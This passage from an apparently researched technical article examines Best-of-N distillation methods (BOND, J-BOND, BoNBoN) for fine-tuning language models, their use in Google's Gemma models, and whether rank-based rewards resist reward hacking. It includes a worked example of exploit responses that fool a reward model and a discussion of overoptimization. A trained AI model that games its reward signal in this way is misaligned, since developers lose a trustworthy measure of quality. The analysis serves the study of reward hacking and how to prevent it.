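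Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and Reddit summaries, using a reference model with 2.8 billion parameters and n = 8. BoNBoN had a much higher win rate than DPO or IPO at a similar KL or response length. In dialogue it won about 85% of comparisons, close to the 89% that exact Best-of-8 would win without ties. DPO and IPO models with similar win rates gave responses nearly twice as long. Training on the Best-of-8 samples alone barely improved on the reference model, which suggests that the contrastive part of the loss matters a lot.

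Gui and colleagues did not compare BoNBoN with PPO or REINFORCE. They suggest that the usual advantage of online methods, which generate new samples during training, may be artificial, but they leave testing this to future work. Their results support BoNBoN over other offline methods but provide little evidence on how it compares with policy-gradient RLHF.

Each group ranks its own method first. BoNBoN clearly won in Gui and colleagues' experiments but supplied only 4% to 7% of the points on the Pareto front in Amini and colleagues' film-review test, and its summaries got much worse at high temperatures. The possible error in the target gap may explain some of this discrepancy.

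Sessa and colleagues report that J-BOND beats variational BoN on Gemma 7B for N from 4 to 512. But they replaced variational BoN's quantile estimates with J-BOND's crude reward, which penalizes a response only if it loses to both of two samples. This reward hardly distinguishes between good responses. With perfect training at N = 512, it would produce responses that rank in the top 1.5% on average, while Best-of-512 averages the top 0.2%. Sessa and colleagues chose it because accurate quantiles would have needed too many samples in their setting. Their result is evidence about methods limited to two reference samples per prompt, but doesn't show how J-BOND compares with variational BoN as Amini and colleagues ran it, with 200 samples per prompt.

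*Faster WIND* comes closer to an independent test of J-BOND, although some of its authors also work at Google DeepMind. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with a variant of J-BOND, a self-play method called SPPO, and their own method, WIND. WIND also aims for a model that wins against its own responses, but it uses the win rate directly instead of its logarithm. After the third round, the J-BOND variant scored 76.1% on GSM8K, between SPPO's 74.9% and WIND's 77.2%. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10 by GPT-4, it came last with 7.78, behind SPPO's 7.91 and WIND's 8.20, and its score had fallen slightly with each round. Here too the new method came first overall. The experiment has no standard RLHF baseline and reports no KL, so it mainly shows that J-BOND's lead over REINFORCE doesn't extend to every alternative.

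### How much of BOND is new

Distilling Best-of-N overlaps with policy-gradient RLHF. The backward-KL part of BOND's loss is a policy gradient with a changed reward. Variational BoN uses PPO, so when Amini and colleagues compare it with PPO, they are comparing two rewards under the same algorithm.

J-BOND differs from the REINFORCE baseline in its rank-based reward, its supervised step and its moving anchor. Sessa and colleagues' experiments give some idea of what the last two contribute. On Gemma 7B, weighting forward and backward KL equally gave a better reward/KL curve than backward KL alone, so the supervised step helps. Updating the anchor gradually, instead of replacing it every 50 steps, gave the same reward at a significantly lower KL. On Gemma 2B, a stronger penalty for moving away from the anchor also improved the trade-off.

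The comparison between J-BOND and the crude version of variational BoN is more useful for explaining J-BOND's lead than for ranking the two methods. Both used the same reward, so the lead must come from the supervised step, the moving anchor or both. Neither requires a Best-of-N target. Other researchers had already used moving anchors with different objectives, and a developer could add one to ordinary RLHF. Sessa and colleagues don't report a REINFORCE run with the raw reward and a moving anchor, which would show how much of the gain depends on imitating Best-of-N.

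### Use in Google's models

In the first version of the BOND paper, from July 2024, Sessa and colleagues state that Google used J-BOND to fine-tune its released models Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. They add that the 7B version of Gemma 1.1 outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 in safety and instruction following. The ICLR version omits the paragraph containing these claims.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes post-training that combined BOND with distillation from a larger model, using rewards from human feedback, from running code and from checking answers to mathematics problems. BOND's choice of Best-of-N over the exponential tilt as its target matters less for pass/fail rewards than for graded scores, such as those from a model of human preferences. With a pass/fail reward, on any one prompt, both targets raise the total probability of correct answers and leave the relative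 probabilities among them unchanged, so at equal KL they are the same distribution.

It is unclear whether Google still uses BOND. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode for reasoning before answering, but doesn't name a reinforcement learning method in its account of instruction tuning. Google's adoption of BOND shows that the method works at production scale, but not how much it contributed, because Google changed many other things in these models at the same time.

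## Whether a rank-based reward protects against reward hacking

A good reward/KL curve is no evidence against reward hacking, because the reward it plots comes from the same reward model used in training. Sessa and colleagues conjecture on theoretical grounds that BOND's log-quantile reward is "more robust to reward hacking compared to standard RLHF" for two reasons. First, the reward depends only on how a response ranks among the reference model's responses, so changing the reward model's scores without changing their order has no effect. Second, the reward is concave: each further step up the ranking adds less reward than the last, so training gains more from avoiding bad responses than from finding the very best ones.

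Sessa and colleagues don't test the conjecture. They report benchmark results and Gemini's judgments, neither of which relies on the reward model, but only for each method's best checkpoints. This would hide any later decline. They also warn that BOND will eventually overoptimize the reward if N is too large.

### An example with 1% exploits

Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses exploit the reward model, getting the highest scores even though they are the worst answers, and that the reward model ranks the other 99% correctly. Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever at least one of its N draws is an exploit, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

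| N | KL (nats) | Exploits under Best-of-N | Win rate according to the reward model | True win rate | Exploits under an exponential tilt at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 4% | 80% | 77% | 26% |
| 8 | 1.204 | 8% | 89% | 82% | 41% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 15% | 94% | 80% | 55% |
| 64 | 3.175 | 47% | 98% | 52% | 80% |
| 128 | 3.860 | 72% | 99% | 28% | 91% |

The true win rate peaks at about N = 9 and then falls, while the win rate according to the reward model keeps rising. By N = 128, the selected responses are much worse than the reference model's own. Using ranks doesn't prevent this, because the reward model ranks the exploits too high. The reward model in this example is very accurate by the usual measure, ordering about 98% of random pairs correctly.

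Ranks do prevent an outlying score from counting for more than its rank. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N draws, so it never multiplies a response's probability by more than N. The exponential tilt has no such limit. The last column of the table assumes that the ordinary responses have almost equal raw scores, so the tilt uses all of its allowed KL to make the exploits more likely. At 1.835 nats, it puts 55% of its probability on them, the most that any model could at that KL.

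The difference is larger for rarer exploits. If only one response in a million is an exploit, Best-of-128 returns one about 0.01% of the time, while a tilt with the same KL could do so 32% of the time. A policy-gradient run would have to sample such an exploit before it could reinforce it, but rare exploits are still the best case for the conjecture.

The benefit of using ranks depends on how the reward model spaces its scores. If the raw scores rise evenly with rank, the tilt at 1.835 nats returns exploits 16% of the time, against 15% for Best-of-16. Ranks can even make hacking worse, for example when the exploits score only slightly higher than the next 19% of responses, which are good answers, and the remaining 80% score much lower. At the KL of Best-of-8, the tilt then returns exploits about 5% of the time, while Best-of-8 returns them 8% of the time because it uses only the order of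 the scores.

The logarithm's concavity does little to reduce exploits. Tilting by the quantile itself uses the same ranks as Best-of-N but omits the logarithm, and it is the case just described in which scores rise evenly with rank. Compared with that case, taking the logarithm lowers the share of exploits by only about one percentage point at both N = 4 and N = 16. The effect is small because the logarithm mainly penalizes responses that the reward model ranks near the bottom, and exploits are bad responses that it ranks near the top.

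### Why iteration weakens the protection

Best-of-N can multiply the share of exploits by at most N. This limit is useful only while N stays small, and BOND's iteration raises the effective N without a fixed ceiling. Each exact round of Best-of-2 can at most double the share, but the rounds compound. In the example, the share rises from 1% to 2% after one round, 15% after four, 72% after seven and 92% after eight.

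J-BOND's simplified reward is almost flat near the top of the ranking, but this does little to limit reward hacking. A model that optimized this reward exactly would multiply the share of exploits by about 1.91 in the first round, compared with 1.99 for exact Best-of-2.

The compute required for ordinary Best-of-N sampling discourages a very large N. Distillation removes this deterrent, and J-BOND has no term that holds the model near the original reference model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about diffusion models: updating the reference as a moving average slows the accumulation of reward tilt, but without a term that ties the model to its initial reference, repeated updates still tend to make it more prone to reward hacking.

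A developer using J-BOND therefore needs an independent measure of quality to decide when to stop. The training reward can't be used for this, because in the example it improves in every round.

### Overoptimization in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022 with a synthetic setup. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and labeled pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

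Best-of-N: d · (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. By these formulas, the gain from Best-of-N falls to zero at four times the KL where it peaks. For reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

Reinforcement learning uses more KL than Best-of-N, and it also needed more before it overoptimized. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods, so this difference doesn't show that Best-of-N is more dangerous. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behavior substantially. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement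 learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but then reached a higher peak gold score than Best-of-N.

That result counts somewhat against the conjecture, since Best-of-N uses only ranks and their reinforcement learning used raw scores. But it doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks, because they compared sampling from a fixed model with PPO training, mostly without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but didn't measurably improve the gold score, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

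Gao and colleagues also considered iteration, but with a new reward model trained on fresh human feedback in each round. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting a run of total distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold score by βd · log k. BOND's rounds all use the same reward model, so this benefit doesn't apply.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested both Best-of-N and the exponential tilt. Under both methods, the peak gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They also proved a limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed:

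gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL budget, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies no matter how a method uses the comparisons, so replacing scores with ranks cannot raise it. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), extra KL doesn't raise the limit and risks overoptimization.

The experiment does not show whether ranks help with rare exploits. Aouad and colleagues approximated the tilt by reweighting 8,192 reference responses per prompt, which leaves out any exploit too rare to appear among them. Their fits also describe how each method's peak grows with data but do not show which method's peak is higher.

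Some evidence from policy training supports limiting the influence of outlying scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes PAR, which rewards a response with the Bradley–Terry probability that it beats a reference response. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the paper attributes PAR's stability to that bound. Averaged over many reference responses, PAR's reward approaches the reward quantile when the gaps between scores are large. The paper also cites work by Kwa and colleagues showing that KL regularization can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extremely large errors are too common.

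A bounded reward isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a baseline run that trained a model on rubric scores, which measure how well a response meets a list of criteria. On a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. Both scores are percentages, so no single response could earn an enormous reward, but the model still overoptimized the proxy.

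### Whether well-tuned Best-of-N is good enough

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed how errors in the reward model affect Best-of-N sampling. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's responses. Best-of-N multiplies no response's probability by more than N, so the mean squared error on the responses it selects is at most Nε², and the average error is at most √N · ε. Compared with some better model π*, the loss in true reward is then at most, up to a constant factor,

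R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √N · ε

where R is the maximum reward and C is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π*. The first term falls with N because more samples are likelier to include a good response. The second rises because they are also likelier to include one that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss really does grow at about this rate, so Best-of-N gets worse beyond a critical N.

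Even the best choice of N can leave a loss of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. Ignoring the other factors, an error of ε = 0.001 would mean a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

A test on GSM8K used Phi-3-Mini as the reference model and drew 8,192 samples per question. With a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model. With reward models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, it raised accuracy by 12% and 13%. In this test, whether a very large N lowered accuracy depended on the reward model.

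Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic alternative that samples from

π_ref(y) · max{ 0, (r(y) − λ)/β }

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, which limits how much a high score can count. The strength of optimization depends on β, so drawing more samples only makes the approximation more accurate. With the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, this method avoided the loss of accuracy. The comparison was generous to it, since they tuned β but held N at 8,192. Still, the method uses raw scores, so resistance to hacking doesn't require ranks.

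Sriraman and Block (2026) reply in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that expected reward is often the wrong measure, because developers usually train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons. Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two reference responses, which is about 2% in the 1% example. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. But it remains hackable, since their bound on the loss contains a term proportional to N times the pairwise error.

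Their remedy is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M, rather than the best one. This raises any response's probability by a factor of at most about M, however large N is. With M = 16, exploits in the example would make up about 16% of the output whether N was 100 or 100,000. The developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain dominant where performance doesn't need to hold up as N grows.

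The two analyses differ mainly in what they count as a loss. Win rate treats a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one the same if both lose the comparison. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward. For ordinary chat quality, their pairwise measure seems more natural. A developer who worries about rare but very harmful answers has more reason to use expected reward, provided the rewards reflect the severity of the harm.

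Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that Soft Best-of-N, which softens the choice among the N samples, reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. The method uses raw scores but still never multiplies a response's probability by more than N. That limit comes from choosing among N reference samples, whether by rank or by raw score.

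### From sampling to a distilled model

The results on Best-of-N concern sampling responses from a reference model and selecting among them. A distilled model that matched Best-of-N exactly would return exploits just as often at the same effective N, but one that matched it imperfectly could return them more often. In the example, a model with a backward KL of only 0.1 nats from Best-of-16 could return exploits up to 33% of the time, instead of 15%.

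Training can also spread an exploit to new prompts. A trained model might learn a general habit, such as unwarranted confidence, from prompts where that habit scored well, while Best-of-N sampling only returns responses that the reference model generated. A developer who notices hacking can lower N when sampling, but fixing a distilled model requires an earlier checkpoint or more training.

No published study appears to have tested whether distilled Best-of-N models hack their reward models less than models trained by standard RLHF do. The nearest evidence is Amini and colleagues' summarization experiment, in which variational BoN outperformed PPO under a separate reward model only at low sampling temperatures. Yang and colleagues' J-BOND variant declined slightly on MT-Bench, which might reflect overoptimization, but they didn't isolate the cause.

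Two companion methods to BOND address other parts of the problem. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several trained policies. All seven WARM authors and eight of the ten WARP authors also worked on BOND. WARM could help where BOND's reward cannot, because combining reward models with different errors may correct an exploit's rank. It would help less with errors the models share, a problem that *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* notes for reward-model ensembles.
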